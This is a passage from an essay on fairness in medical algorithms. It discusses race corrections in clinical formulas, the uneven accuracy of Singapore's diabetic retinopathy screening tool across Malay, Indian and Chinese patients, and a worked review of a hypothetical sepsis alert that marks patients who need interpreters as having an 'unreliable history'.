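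In *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* (2024), the philosopher Lily Hu argues that races are social positions. To be Black in a society is to be placed, because of features such as skin colour, in a position that goes with a particular pattern of schooling, housing, income and treatment by others. An algorithm that acts on the correlations making up that position therefore acts on race, whether or not race is one of its inputs. Hu rejects the usual approach, which tries to isolate the causal effect of race from everything that goes with it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) describes the classic experiment of this kind, in which researchers send employers matching applications that differ only in whether the name sounds Black or white.

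On Hu's account, removing race from a formula does not make the formula race-blind or the hospital neutral. The bowel cancer model without race still relied on participants' own reports of their family history, which were probably less reliable for Black participants. If unequal access to medical information is part of what it is to be Black in America, the model was already using race, and using it badly. The same could be true of the care algorithm that ranked patients by cost. Hu's account therefore gives less support to simply removing race than its starting point might suggest.

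Hu also needs to say which correlations make up the social position and which merely accompany it. Black Americans have higher blood pressure on average, but few people would say that a doctor who treats high blood pressure is acting on race. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* offers an alternative that keeps the language of causes but treats race as a summary of the many features that constitute it. Under either view, a reviewer would look beyond the variable called race to others that play the same role.

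### How far accuracy answers the charge

On Hellman's account, a race correction that improves predictions may still demean people, though the improvement bears on what the correction expresses. If the correction helps the patients it singles out, and no measurement the hospital could reasonably make would do as well, a well-informed person can explain its use on ordinary medical grounds. Without those facts, the explanation that comes to mind is the old belief in natural differences between the races.

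Bowel cancer screening passes this test, and the football settlement fails it badly. The lung values fail because they predict no better than a single standard. The kidney equation falls in between, and its standing has changed over time. In 1999 a developer could say that increasing Black patients' estimated kidney function was the best available way to avoid calling healthy Black patients ill. That excuse became much weaker once laboratories could measure cystatin C.

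Manski and colleagues imagine two health systems that differ only in whether their predictions use race, and ask which one fully informed patients would choose. A Black patient worried about bowel cancer would probably choose the system that uses race. If she were waiting for a kidney under the old equation, she would choose the other. This thought experiment is a good way to identify patients' interests, but a person may choose a demeaning service to avoid a missed cancer. Her choice shows that the benefit is worth the insult to her, but the hospital still has a reason to look for a way to provide the benefit without the insult.

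For the kidney test, that means paying for cystatin C testing, at least when a patient's estimate is close to an important cut-off. For bowel cancer, it means helping patients find out their family history if they do not know it, and recording "not known" separately from "none". As the records improve, family history should begin to predict cancer equally well for everyone, and the hospital can test each year whether its model still needs race as an input.

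## A screening tool that works less well for a minority: the Singapore case

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that senses light. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can lead to blindness without early treatment, so doctors in Singapore advise people with diabetes to have their retinas photographed every year. Trained graders study the photographs and pick out the patients who need a specialist. A team at Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, built a deep-learning system to help with this work and trained it to recognise the disease using photographs that graders had already labelled.

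The system never receives a patient's ethnicity, but in tests it missed more disease in Malay patients than in Indian or Chinese ones. Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World*, argue that it is permissible for Singapore to use it anyway. The football settlement was easy to condemn partly because it left Black players worse off, but in Singapore even the patients the tool serves worst may be better off with it than without it.

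### How many patients the tool misses

The developers measured how well the tool finds referable retinopathy, meaning disease serious enough to need a specialist. The table converts their results into numbers of patients and adds the lowest sensitivity that Muyskens and colleagues give for human graders.

| | Sensitivity | Missed per 1,000 with the disease | Specificity | False alarms per 1,000 without it |
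|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, Malay patients | 97.1% | 29 | 82% | 180 |
| Tool, Indian patients | 99.3% | 7 | 73% | 270 |
| Tool, Chinese patients | 100% | 0 | 76% | 240 |
| Human graders | 90% | 100 | 99% | 10 |

On these figures, the tool would miss about 3 in every 100 Malay patients with the disease and almost no Chinese patients with it. But graders at their weakest would miss more than three times as many Malay patients as the tool would.

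Malay patients also had the fewest false alarms. This is probably connected to the missed cases, since a tool that is less likely to flag one group's photographs will miss more disease in that group and raise fewer false alarms. The screening programme could catch some of the missed cases by flagging Malay patients' photographs at a lower score. If graders check every flagged photograph, this would give them more work but would not send more healthy people to hospital. The tool would still not work equally well for everyone, because it also ranked Malay patients' photographs slightly less accurately.

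### What the original trial can support

The developers published their trial in 2017. They had trained the tool on photographs of 13,099 patients in the national screening programme, about 74 per cent of them Chinese, 12 per cent Malay and 11 per cent Indian. They then tested it on later patients in the same programme and on ten other groups in several countries. The figures for each ethnic group in Singapore come from three separate surveys, of 763 Malay, 1,128 Indian and 484 Chinese patients.

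Those surveys are small for this purpose. Only about 140 eyes in the Malay survey had moderate retinopathy or worse, so a sensitivity of 97.1 per cent means the tool missed four or five of them. The confidence interval runs from 92.5 to 98.9 per cent for Malay patients and from 92.5 to 100 per cent for Chinese patients. Muyskens and colleagues call the gap statistically significant, but the intervals overlap so much that the true gap could be zero or more than twice as large as the one observed.

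The comparison with human graders also needs more care, because it uses figures from different sets of photographs. Muyskens and colleagues reason that if graders catch 90 per cent of cases and the tool catches 97 per cent of Malay cases, about 7 more in every 100 Malay patients with the disease will reach a specialist. The graders' figure comes from the national programme. On those photographs, the tool caught 90.5 per cent of referable cases and the graders 91.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool's clear advantage was with sight-threatening disease, where it caught every case and the graders caught 88.5 per cent.

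A later pilot tested SELENA+, the system that Singapore went on to adopt, on 1,712 patients. The graders caught 98.9 per cent of referable cases and SELENA+ caught 94.7 per cent, but SELENA+ was again better at finding sight-threatening disease. Malay patients therefore probably benefit more from the detection of the worst cases, and from faster and cheaper screening, than from the seven extra referrals. This is still a considerable benefit, because the programme exists to find sight-threatening disease.

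### Why so few Malay patients reach a specialist

Malays make up 13.5 per cent of Singapore's population but at least 20 per cent of its people with diabetes, and their diabetes is on average less well controlled. Muyskens and colleagues put the Malay share of referrals to eye specialists at 7.3 per cent, although one would expect it to be more than a fifth.

There are many possible reasons why Malay Singaporeans might not seek care. Malays are on average closer to the poverty line, and some do gig work without paid leave, so a morning at a clinic costs them income. Researchers have found that Chinese Singaporeans tend to judge Malay job candidates as less competent than others with similar credentials, which gives Malay employees a reason to avoid being seen taking time off. Some patients distrust doctors after bad experiences. Clinics are short of Malay and Tamil interpreters, although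 both are official languages. Some Malay Muslims believe that their health is in God's hands and do not seek treatment, while others see looking after the body as a religious duty.

Doctors' prejudice may also contribute, but Muyskens and colleagues doubt that it is the whole explanation. Indian patients report discrimination in health care most often, yet they do not have a similar shortfall in referrals. Muyskens and colleagues claim only that a significant part of the inequality has blameworthy causes.

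The tool's effect on the gap would depend on what causes the gap. Muyskens and colleagues consider two extreme possibilities. In one, Malay patients attend screening as often as everyone else, but the graders are biased against them. In the other, the graders are fair, but fewer Malay patients attend. The table shows both cases for 1,000 patients who attend screening and have referable disease.

| | Biased graders | Lower attendance |
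|---|---|---|
| Malay patients among the 1,000 | 200 | 73 |
| Malay patients referred by graders | 63 | 66 |
| Other patients referred by graders | 800 | 834 |
| Malay share of referrals | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Malay patients referred with the tool | 194 | 71 |
| Other patients referred with the tool | 800 | 927 |
| Malay share of referrals | 19.5% | 7.1% |

If the graders are biased, the tool nearly closes the gap. But that would require the graders to miss about two-thirds of Malay cases while catching all cases among other patients, even though they work from anonymised photographs. Muyskens and colleagues themselves find it hard to see how such a bias would operate.

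If attendance explains the gap, the tool adds referrals for five Malay patients and 93 others. The Malay share of referrals falls from 7.3 to 7.1 per cent because the tool helps other patients slightly more and doesn't bring more people to the clinic. This calculation assumes that graders catch 90 per cent of cases in every group, which the trial's like-for-like comparison puts in doubt.

The truth probably lies between the two. In the screening records that the developers used, about 12 per cent of patients were Malay, well below their share of people with diabetes, so lower attendance is probably part of the explanation, but it does not explain the further drop from 12 to 7.3 per cent. Some family doctors may be failing to pass on referrals. The 7.3 per cent may also be a poor guide, because it comes from a study of whether patients kept their specialist appointments, not from a count of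 everyone referred. *Nonadherence to Diabetes Complications Screening in a Multiethnic Asian Population*, the plan for a new study, notes that Singapore lacks current data on who misses eye screening.

### The argument for permitting the tool

Muyskens and colleagues treat the choice as a conflict between utility, which they define as the total health gain for the population, and equity, the absence of unfair and avoidable differences between groups. They start from the claim that no medical dataset or health system is free of the effects of social inequality. A hospital that refused every biased tool would therefore refuse every tool, leaving its patients with care that is also biased.

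They accept that there is a strong reason not to use a tool that is more biased than existing care, but they think other reasons outweigh it in this case. Every ethnic group gains from the tool, the gap between the groups is small, and early treatment prevents blindness and job loss. Withholding the tool because the gain is uneven would level down, since Malay patients would lose their share of the benefit too. And if the tool replaces prejudiced human judgement, the unfairness that remains may be less objectionable in kind, even if the gap is larger.

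From this they conclude more generally that a health system may use a biased tool if the tool reduces the influence of bias, or if its benefits are large and every group shares in them, even unequally. If Malay patients gained nothing, the case for the tool would be much weaker, though compensation might still justify using it. They also recommend that Singapore introduce the tool together with efforts to make screening easier to attend and more acceptable to Malay patients.

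The argument is convincing against anyone who would keep the tool out of clinics until it is perfect, but less convincing as a general rule. The second condition is sufficient by itself and sets no limit on how unequal the benefits may be. Suppose a tool found 200 more cases in every 1,000 among the majority and five more among a minority. Muyskens and colleagues say that the size of the inequality matters, but their rule would still allow this tool. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*, which discusses Singapore's regulations, quotes the rule and asks regulators to clarify when developers may sell a biased tool and when doctors may rely on one.

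The programme also has options besides using the tool as it is or not using it, which the argument tends to leave out. It could set a lower threshold for Malay patients, or have graders re-read the photographs of Malay patients whom the tool has cleared. If 12 per cent of 120,000 patients a year are Malay and the tool clears about four in five of them, graders would re-read the photographs of fewer than 12,000 people a year. A programme that expects the tool to halve its graders' work could manage this. Some people would object to treating patients differently by ethnicity, but the extra reading would give more attention to those whom the tool serves worst, much as the bowel cancer model gives more screening to Black patients.

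Even if Malay patients gain as a group, some individuals may lose. The tool misses 29 Malay patients in every 1,000, and graders might have caught some of them. If the tool clears a woman whose photograph a grader would have flagged, and she then loses part of her sight, she is harmed. Whether she is also wronged depends on whether the people running the programme had good reason to think the tool was better for patients like her, and whether they checked.

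### Whether using the tool is disrespectful

Muyskens and colleagues consider the objection that using a tool that widens an unjust gap expresses disrespect for Malay people. They accept that this could in principle be a reason against a biased tool, but they find it hard to see using this tool as disrespectful when it will probably lead to more diagnoses. They also think the reason for the lower accuracy matters. Many medical devices work less well on some bodies than on others, and they give the example of the pulse oximeter, which is often less accurate on dark skin. If the retinal tool's errors have a similar origin, they see no connection with disrespect. They argue that if the tool is disrespectful, so are many devices in everyday use.

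The point about diagnoses is relevant but not decisive, because on Hellman's account a service can benefit people and still demean them. The other evidence favours the developers. They trained the tool on patients from the national programme, included Malay patients in nearly the same proportion as in the population, and published separate results for each group. A well-informed observer would find it hard to interpret these choices as expressing the view that Malay patients matter less. The tool also does not single out Malay patients, unlike the old kidney and lung formulas, which singled out Black patients.

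The comparison with pulse oximeters is a poor defence because it relies on people finding it absurd to accuse an oximeter of disrespect. The accusation is reasonable, given how long the device's errors went uncorrected, so someone who accepts the comparison could as easily conclude that both devices wrong patients as that neither does. The comparison also assumes that the retinal tool's errors come from differences between patients' bodies. Indian patients tend to have more retinal pigment than Chinese patients, yet the tool missed very few of their cases, and Muyskens and colleagues report no evidence that pigment affects the detection of retinopathy.

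### Whether a tool can subordinate people without insulting them

A critic who accepts all this can still object on Moreau's grounds, because a structural accommodation need not insult anyone. The developers used the records of people who attended screening, so the dataset suits the groups that find it easiest to attend. The obstacles that keep Malay patients away from screening also kept their photographs out of the training data. Malays were 12 per cent of the training group, which looks fair compared with their share of the population, but they are at least 20 per cent of the people who need the tool.

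The tool is used in a society where Malays already have a lower position. Employers doubt their competence, and people may attribute their poor health to their religion or habits. When the tool gives a Malay patient a false all-clear, her doctor has a reason to discount her complaint of blurred vision. If she later loses her sight, others may assume that she neglected her diabetes. Sight is also close to a basic good in Moreau's sense, since people who lose it often lose their work and independence.

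On this view, absolute gains for Malay patients do not answer the objection. Standing is relative, so a group can get better care every year and still fall further behind. A government that repeatedly accepts small gaps because everyone gains could end up with a health service in which Malay patients always gain least, even though each decision passed the test that Muyskens and colleagues propose and nobody chose that result.

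This is a serious objection, especially its last part, but several facts weaken it as a criticism of this tool. Indian patients made up an even smaller share of the training data than Malays did, yet the tool did not do worst for them. The shortage of Malay photographs may have contributed to the gap, but something else must explain part of it, and that may be chance, since the tool missed so few eyes.

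The gap is also small. If the programme screens between 120,000 and 200,000 people a year, 12 per cent of them are Malay and about 3 per cent have referable disease, a sensitivity of 97.1 per cent means that the tool would miss between 12 and 21 Malay patients a year. That matters a great deal to those patients, but it is unlikely to affect how Singaporeans see Malays as a group. Low attendance leaves far more Malay patients undiagnosed and is much more plausibly part of Malays' subordination. A critic can correctly reply that Moreau is concerned with many small practices that support one another. That is a reason to fix the tool along with the other practices, but not to remove it from clinics.

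Removing the tool would not improve Malay patients' standing. If it does catch more sight-threatening disease, more of them would go blind without it, and they would still attend less often and have trouble finding an interpreter. The relational objection is better understood as a claim about what the programme should do next. If the programme knows about the gap and can narrow it cheaply but does not try, it is treating Malay patients' sight as less important than everyone else's. It would then be discounting their interests in Eidelson's sense, even though the tool had not changed.

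Using this tool probably wrongs nobody, provided that it finds at least as much dangerous disease in Malay patients as graders do and that the programme is working to improve it. Those who give more weight to relative standing may consider its use a pro tanto wrong, outweighed by its benefits. The two views lead to the same practical recommendations, but only the second implies that the programme owes Malay patients something in return.

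### What Singapore uses now

Singapore has used SELENA+ in its screening programme since 2020. According to *RIE项目之一：人工智能眼疾分析系统引入23家综合诊所 每年服务多达20万患者* (2026), a report in the Chinese-language newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, 23 public clinics use it to screen between 120,000 and 200,000 people with diabetes a year. It analyses a patient's photographs in about three minutes, and also looks for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration. Staff still check its reports, but the authorities plan to let it issue them automatically for patients who do not need a referral. They expect this to cut the work by about half and let staff concentrate on the other patients.

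That plan would make any gap in sensitivity matter more. While people check every report, a grader may notice a case that SELENA+ has missed. Once SELENA+ clears patients automatically, nobody will look at those photographs until the next screening. Patients who come back every year have another chance of a diagnosis before the disease advances, but those who attend irregularly may not. If Malay patients attend less often, the same error will harm them more.

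The public evidence on accuracy includes little about ethnicity. In *Efficacy of the SELENA+ system* (2021), Singapore's Ministry of Health told parliament that staff had run 38,215 cases from six clinics through the system. It preliminarily concluded that accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was comparable to that of existing care. The ministry gave one overall judgement, and a tool could match existing care overall while being less accurate for a group that makes up an eighth of the patients.

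### Facts that would change the verdict

The most important missing fact is how SELENA+ and the graders compare on the same photographs of Malay patients. Suppose graders catch 98 per cent of sight-threatening cases among these patients and SELENA+ catches 94 per cent. Malay patients would then be worse off than before, both conditions in Muyskens and colleagues' argument could fail, and automatic all-clears for Malay patients would be hard to defend. If the figures were reversed, the case for using SELENA+ would be stronger than the one Muyskens and colleagues made.

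It also matters which cases the tool misses, because patients with moderate disease can often safely wait a year but those whose retinas are growing fragile new blood vessels cannot. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, tested eight commercial tools on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. Each tool's sensitivity typically varied between groups by less than two percentage points for the more serious grades of disease, and by more for milder disease affecting the centre of the retina. If the gap in Singapore follows this pattern, it is less worrying than the figure of 97.1 per cent suggests.

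To compare the three main ethnic groups fairly, Rudnicka and colleagues decided in advance that the lower ends of the groups' confidence intervals should be within one percentage point of each other for the most serious disease. They calculated that this required 200,000 visits. Singapore's programme screens about that many people in one or two years, so it could run a similar test on its own records. Rudnicka and colleagues invited the maker of SELENA+ to take part, but it was not among the eight companies that did.

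A better alternative would also change the verdict, because Muyskens and colleagues defend the imperfect tool only until a less biased one is available. One of the tools in the English test, EyeArt, detected between 97.8 and 98.6 per cent of referable cases in each ethnic group that Rudnicka and colleagues compared, when the photographs were clear enough to grade. But it also flagged about 40 per cent of patients who had no referable disease, and Malays were not among the groups compared, so Singapore could not assume that buying it would solve the problem. If a local test found a tool that was equally safe and performed more evenly across ethnic groups, however, Singapore would need a good reason to keep the old one.

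Xinhua's *Singapore launches national AI medical model initiative using local clinical data* (2026) describes SIMFONI, a national project to train medical models, including some for eye disease, on local patients' data, because most existing models were trained on Western populations. Local data would help, but most local patients are Chinese, and the records will again come from people who attended clinics. The project could remove the gap if it collects more photographs from Malay patients than their attendance would supply. If it does not, its developers will have less excuse than those in 2017 did, because the gap is now public.

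The tool's effect on attendance could matter more than its accuracy. Lianhe Zaobao reports that clinics can now tell patients about signs of disease within an hour instead of weeks later. This may help people who cannot easily take a second day off. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that patients who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend a specialist follow-up as those who did not. If Malay patients in Singapore respond in the same way, the tool could narrow the gap in treatment even while slightly widening the gap in detection.

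The savings could pay for outreach too. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites an estimate that combining the tool with human graders would save Singapore $15 per patient. For 120,000 patients a year, that comes to $1.8 million. The charity Diabetes Singapore already has screening vans with its own SELENA+ machines, according to HealthXchange's *Diabetes S'pore to deploy AI system for screening of patients*. If the government spent part of the savings on more vans, evening clinics and Malay-speaking staff, it would be acting on the condition that Muyskens and colleagues attached to their recommendation. If it kept the savings and attendance stayed the same, the relational objection would be much harder to answer.

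## Running the evaluation: evidence, reasons owed to patients, and remedies

The verdict on Singapore's screening tool depends on facts that are still missing and on what the programme does next for Malay patients. Many reviews will reach similarly conditional verdicts, so a reviewer should record each complaint and the evidence that would refute it. Whoever checks the tool a year later can then tell whether the verdict still holds.

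### A record for one sepsis alert

Suppose a hospital buys a sepsis alert of the kind described earlier, which sends a nurse to any ward patient who scores 60 or more out of 100. The alert replaces routine nurse checks of each patient for signs of sepsis. The software uses temperature, pulse, blood results and any symptoms that nurses typed into the notes. When the notes contain few symptoms, the screen marks the patient "unreliable history". One patient in five needs an interpreter, and nurses often assess these patients without one.

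After a year, the hospital has these figures:

| | Patients who need an interpreter | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 400 |
| Share of cases nurses found under the old routine | 55% | 65% |
| Cases the alert finds | 60 (60%) | 320 (80%) |
| False alarms | 190 | 760 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 24% | 30% |
| Typical time until a nurse arrives | 21 minutes | 12 minutes |
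| Patients marked "unreliable history" | 900 (45%) | 400 (5%) |

Both groups seem to do better than before, but the gap between them has grown from 10 percentage points to 20. The smaller group had only 100 cases, so the alert's true sensitivity for that group could be between about 50 and 69 per cent. The hospital therefore cannot be sure that these patients have gained.

The reviewer's record might look like this:

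| Complaint | Evidence for it | What would refute it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm: the alert misses cases among these patients that the hospital could have found | It misses 40 of 100 cases, against 80 of 400. In 24 of the 40, a relative or interpreter later described symptoms that nobody had recorded | A larger sample closes the gap, or no affordable change would find more cases | Very serious, strong evidence |
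| Demeaning: the "unreliable history" mark expresses that these patients' word counts for less | Nurses take 21 minutes to arrive, but only 13 when a patient who needs an interpreter has no mark | Well-informed patients and staff mostly interpret the mark as a prompt to call an interpreter, and nurses do call one | Serious, fairly strong evidence |
| Discounted interests: managers gave these patients' safety less weight | The hospital tested the alert by age and sex only. The head of interpreting warned managers in March, and they did nothing until October. They dealt with noisy alerts on the private ward in two weeks | Minutes show that managers tried to investigate in March and had a good reason for the delay | Moderate before March, serious afterwards |
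| Lower position: the mark adds to a wider habit of disbelieving people who speak little English | The mark appears in discharge letters, which family doctors and benefits assessors read | Other services never see the mark, or it makes no difference to them | Moderate, weak evidence |
| No reasons: patients cannot find out about the mark or challenge it | The hospital's leaflet does not mention the alert, and nobody has the job of correcting errors | Staff explain the mark on request, in the patient's language, and remove it when it is wrong | Moderate, strong evidence |

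The reviewer should fill in the third column before looking at the evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer who already believes the mark is insulting may treat slow visits as proof and dismiss quick visits as luck.

The last column separates the seriousness of a complaint from the strength of the evidence because they call for different responses. A serious complaint with weak evidence is a reason to investigate further. The column contains no scores because adding scores together would count some facts twice. The slow visits, for example, support both the complaint about harm and the complaint about demeaning patients.

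Someone who holds a distributive account could reasonably say the first row matters most. If the alert worked as well for patients who need an interpreter as it does for others, it would find 20 more cases a year. If late treatment raises the risk of death by ten percentage points, finding those cases would save about two lives a year. But at least 800 of the 900 marked patients never had sepsis, so missed cases cannot explain those patients' complaint.

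### Evidence from patients

Disrespect is harder to measure than missed sepsis. Entwistle and colleagues, who understand it as a failure to relate to people as equals, point out that it can consist of a sigh or a glance that nobody else sees. Patients' experience does not always match what staff believe they are expressing. People who run programmes to improve care tend to want clear numbers, so they can easily neglect disrespect.

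They suggest that hospitals ask patients and their families whether staff treated them as equals. At the hospital with the sepsis alert, perhaps 62 per cent of patients who need an interpreter say yes, against 85 per cent of others. A survey printed only in English would miss most patients who need an interpreter. Patients also judge their treatment partly by comparing it with how staff treat other patients, so a reviewer can use figures such as the waiting times to decide where to start asking questions.

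Medical notes are another source. Entwistle and colleagues mention recent studies of disrespectful language in them, and a reviewer could do something similar on a small scale by counting how often nurses write that a patient "claims" to be in pain instead of "is" in pain. This count would not rely on anyone's memory of a conversation.

The number of complaints is much weaker evidence. Entwistle and colleagues argue that staff are especially likely to ignore or disbelieve marginalised people who object to their treatment, and that people who find nobody listening may stop objecting. If a ward receives no complaints from patients who need an interpreter, it may have no usable way for them to complain. Some patients who distrust a model also avoid the hospital or withhold information from staff, a problem that medical researchers call informed mistrust. The missing information then makes the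 model's data worse.

Many patients will not know that a formula uses race, so an interviewer should first explain what the formula does, then ask what the patient thinks its use of race implies, and finally ask whether the patient would accept it if it helped find more disease. An interviewer who asked only about "race in medicine" could miss that the same person welcomes it in one formula and objects to it in another.

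Many writers on medical AI recommend consulting patients. *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (Efird, Park and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 166 articles and found wide support for involving varied groups in developing, introducing and evaluating models. But 106 of the articles were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces, and only 22 defined health equity. The review is better evidence that people agree on consultation than that consultation makes tools fairer. If a hospital consults patients before deciding what it means by fairness, their answers may also rest on several different meanings of the word.

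Patients who join a panel are unusual in having the time and confidence to do so. They can tell the hospital how the "unreliable history" mark looks to them, but they cannot consent to it for the other 900 people. The reviewer should record any disagreement among panel members, who took part, and which languages they spoke.

### The reasons a hospital owes its patients

Consultation involves a few patients, usually before or after a tool affects anyone's care. Giovanola and Tiribelli (2022) argue in *Beyond bias and discrimination* that hospitals also owe something to each patient a tool is used on. In their view, medical AI researchers have treated fairness as the absence of bias, and bias almost entirely as a matter of how a tool distributes accuracy or resources.

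They first object to this on its own terms, because a model without race or sex among its inputs can still be unfair. For example, an American health insurer may charge smokers more, and smoking is especially common among people in harsh circumstances, who already have trouble paying for care.

Their own account of fairness has three components. Two come from the philosopher John Rawls and concern distribution:

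- *Fair equality of opportunity* requires that people have real chances, whatever their social position. In medicine this means helping patients to use a service, since a formal right to it may be worth little to them.
- The *difference principle* directs attention to the prospects of the worst off.
- The *equal right to justification* comes from the philosopher Rainer Forst, who holds that no relations should exist that people cannot adequately justify to those involved in them. This is the socio-relational component.

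All three rest on respect for persons, which Giovanola and Tiribelli think has two sides. One, recognition respect, treats everyone alike as a person. The other, for which they follow the philosopher Robert Noggle, treats people as particular individuals with their own attachments and projects. For example, an elderly woman may need help with a programme that accepts only online applications, or she may be good with computers and need none. A system can fail her by offering no help when she needs it or by assuming that she needs it when she doesn't.

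They call their solution the "explicitly" clause. A tool may use traits such as age, sex and race to work out who might need extra support, but patients should get that support only if they ask for it. The tool should also show patients which group it has put them in and why, so that they can correct it. At the hospital with the sepsis alert, this would help a man whose record says he needs a Somali interpreter because a clerk ticked a box in 2004. He has spoken fluent English for twenty years and wants the record updated.

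The right to justification covers the data that go into a tool, the way it reaches a result, and the result itself. Patients should learn, in terms they can understand, which information and correlations led to their profile. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not think the right requires publishing the whole model. A nurse could tell a patient, "The alert relies partly on what we write down about how you feel. We hadn't written much, so it gave you a low score." The patient could then describe her symptoms, and the hospital would learn something about its alert.

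On their account, the people behind a tool know and control far more than the people it assesses, and a right to these explanations narrows that difference. It also lets patients whom staff have wrongly disbelieved challenge the record that others rely on.

Developers would have to find ways to make their models intelligible without giving up trade secrets. Policymakers would have to decide when a tool is the best way to achieve fairness, support patients who contest its results, and prohibit it if nobody can meet a patient's request for justification.

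This proposal is demanding and partly vague. Giovanola and Tiribelli do not say how much explanation is enough. A list of inputs might satisfy one patient, while another wants to know why the hospital set the threshold at 60. The prohibition could also do serious harm if regulators applied it strictly. A sepsis model that nobody can fully explain might find far more cases than one that is easy to understand, and most patients would probably accept evidence that it works for people like them as reason enough to use it.

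The "explicitly" clause is also a problem in sepsis, because patients are often confused or barely conscious, and those who most need an interpreter are the least able to ask for one. Giovanola and Tiribelli seem to allow for this by writing that a tool may offer support if a patient asks or if the tool has "properly recognised" the need. But if the tool's output can determine who needs help, the clause no longer protects the man with the outdated record. A workable version would have staff offer help to everyone who might need it and make it easy to refuse. In an emergency, they would act first and explain afterwards.

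Giovanola and Tiribelli also leave open how their account should vary between countries, for instance where people hold the state, rather than the market, responsible for distributing care.

### Matching the remedy to the complaint

Hospitals tend to use whichever remedy their supplier offers, often retraining. The table matches six common remedies with the complaints they can address.

| Remedy | Complaint it can answer | Example | What it may leave unresolved |
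|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on better data | The tool has seen too few patients like these | More photographs of dark skin for a mole tool | Why nobody collected the data sooner |
| Change the target | The tool predicts something that unequal care has distorted | Predicting illness instead of cost | Too few places on the programme |
| Drop a variable | An input singles people out without a good medical reason | The psychiatric diagnosis in the appointment tool | Other inputs that stand in for it |
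| Explain and allow corrections | Patients cannot learn how the tool classified them | The "unreliable history" mark | Errors that patients cannot detect |
| Add care around the tool | The same error does more damage to one group, or the tool lacks information about its members | Interpreters on the wards | The flaw in the tool |
| Withdraw the tool | Patients are worse off with it, or it demeans them and no change would fix that | The football settlement's racial baselines | What staff should use instead |

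Dropping a variable needs the most caution, since taking race out of the bowel cancer model would have led some Black patients to miss screening. Withdrawing a tool can also hurt the people who complained about it. If the sepsis alert does find five more cases than nurses did among patients who need an interpreter, switching it off would put those five patients back in danger.

Suppose the hospital takes the simplest course and lowers the threshold from 60 to 45 for patients who need an interpreter. The alert now finds 80 of their 100 cases, the same share as for everyone else. False alarms among them double from 190 to 380, which the managers accept because missing sepsis is worse than an unnecessary blood test. The managers report that they have closed the gap, and in sensitivity they have. They have also avoided levelling down, since nobody else's care has suffered.

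But nurses still assess these patients without an interpreter. They now wake more of them at night to take blood, without being able to explain why, and 900 people a year still have "unreliable history" on their records. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, warns that systems can produce good material outcomes while misrepresenting people, and this alert is a clear example. The hospital has adjusted it to compensate for what these patients don't report, when it could have asked them how they felt.

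A distributive theorist could count explanations among the goods to be distributed, and a hospital that measured how often staff explained blood tests would have noticed that patients received too few explanations. But the mark would be insulting even if staff explained every test perfectly.

A better plan combines remedies that take different amounts of time. The hospital can lower the threshold today, because delay may kill someone, and also remove the mark today, because nobody needs it. Arranging for interpreters to ask about symptoms on admission and once a day will take some months. As the notes improve, the hospital can check whether the original threshold works equally well for both groups and, if it does, restore it. The hospital also owes the families of patients whose sepsis it missed an honest account of what happened.

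Some nurses may go on treating these patients' accounts as unreliable after the mark is gone. Entwistle and colleagues recommend the philosopher Regina Rini's approach of speaking privately to people about small slights they may not have intended, on the assumption that they want to do better. This suits nurses on a busy ward who picked up the habit from the software, but it would be too mild for a manager who ignored a written warning for seven months.

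### Whether anyone can audit social meaning

A critic may accept the record's first row but doubt the second. Two auditors counting missed cases should get the same number, but two people interpreting the phrase "unreliable history" may disagree, and it is unclear whose interpretation should count.

In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) discuss a related difficulty in evaluating systems that produce text and images of social groups. Researchers often test these systems by asking whether the depictions are accurate. Engelmann and Susser think this test is inadequate because groups change and have disputed boundaries, their members disagree about how to depict them, and nobody has clear authority to settle those disagreements. Even an accurate depiction can help keep a group in a lower position.

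Following the political theorist Nancy Fraser, they propose asking whether a depiction makes people less able to participate in society as equals, rather than whether it is accurate. This helps with the sepsis alert, because the mark is accurate in the sense that the notes of the 900 patients really are incomplete. The audit should focus on the consequences of calling these patients unreliable, many of which an auditor can observe. The auditor can check whether nurses ask marked patients fewer questions, whether anyone acts when a marked patient reports pain, and whether anyone has ever succeeded in having the mark removed.

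This answers much of the objection, but some messages have no visible effect on how people participate. In those cases a reviewer has to use judgement, as employers and courts already do when they decide whether a remark was racist or a joke was harassment. Their decisions can be wrong, but few people conclude that insults at work cannot be investigated. Error rates also depend on judgement, for instance about which patients counted as having sepsis.

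Where careful people still disagree, the record should include their disagreement. The hospital can then consider the harm of being wrong in each direction. Deleting a phrase from a screen does almost no harm, so even an uncertain complaint is enough reason to do it. Giving up an accurate predictor of a fatal illness would require much firmer evidence.

### Whether contested premises can support public rules

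*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* challenges both distributive and relational reviewers. It starts from the idea that calling an algorithm biased, in a law, a guideline or a campaign, amounts to demanding that somebody fix it, stop using it or compensate the people it affects. People trying to exert power over others may make such a demand only if nobody could reasonably disagree with it. Otherwise they are imposing their will on their moral equals.

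Disagreement counts as reasonable only if it persists between well-motivated people who reason flawlessly from equally good evidence. Even with this high standard, the paper concludes that most definitions of algorithmic bias fail, because they assume that inequality is bad in itself. Prioritarians, libertarians and people who only want everyone to have enough can all reasonably reject that assumption.

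Most definitions also assume that it is wrong to add to an unjust pattern. The paper's counterexample is Taylor Swift. If prejudices about race and looks have helped her career, every ticket she sells widens an unjust inequality, but it is hard to believe that she acts wrongly by selling them.

The paper proposes a narrower test. People may publicly call an algorithm biased against a group only if it meets three conditions:

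1. It is less accurate for that group than for others.
2. Using it violates distributive justice even on the most permissive reasonable view.
3. Nobody could reasonably deny that its users caused the violation by shirking their responsibilities.

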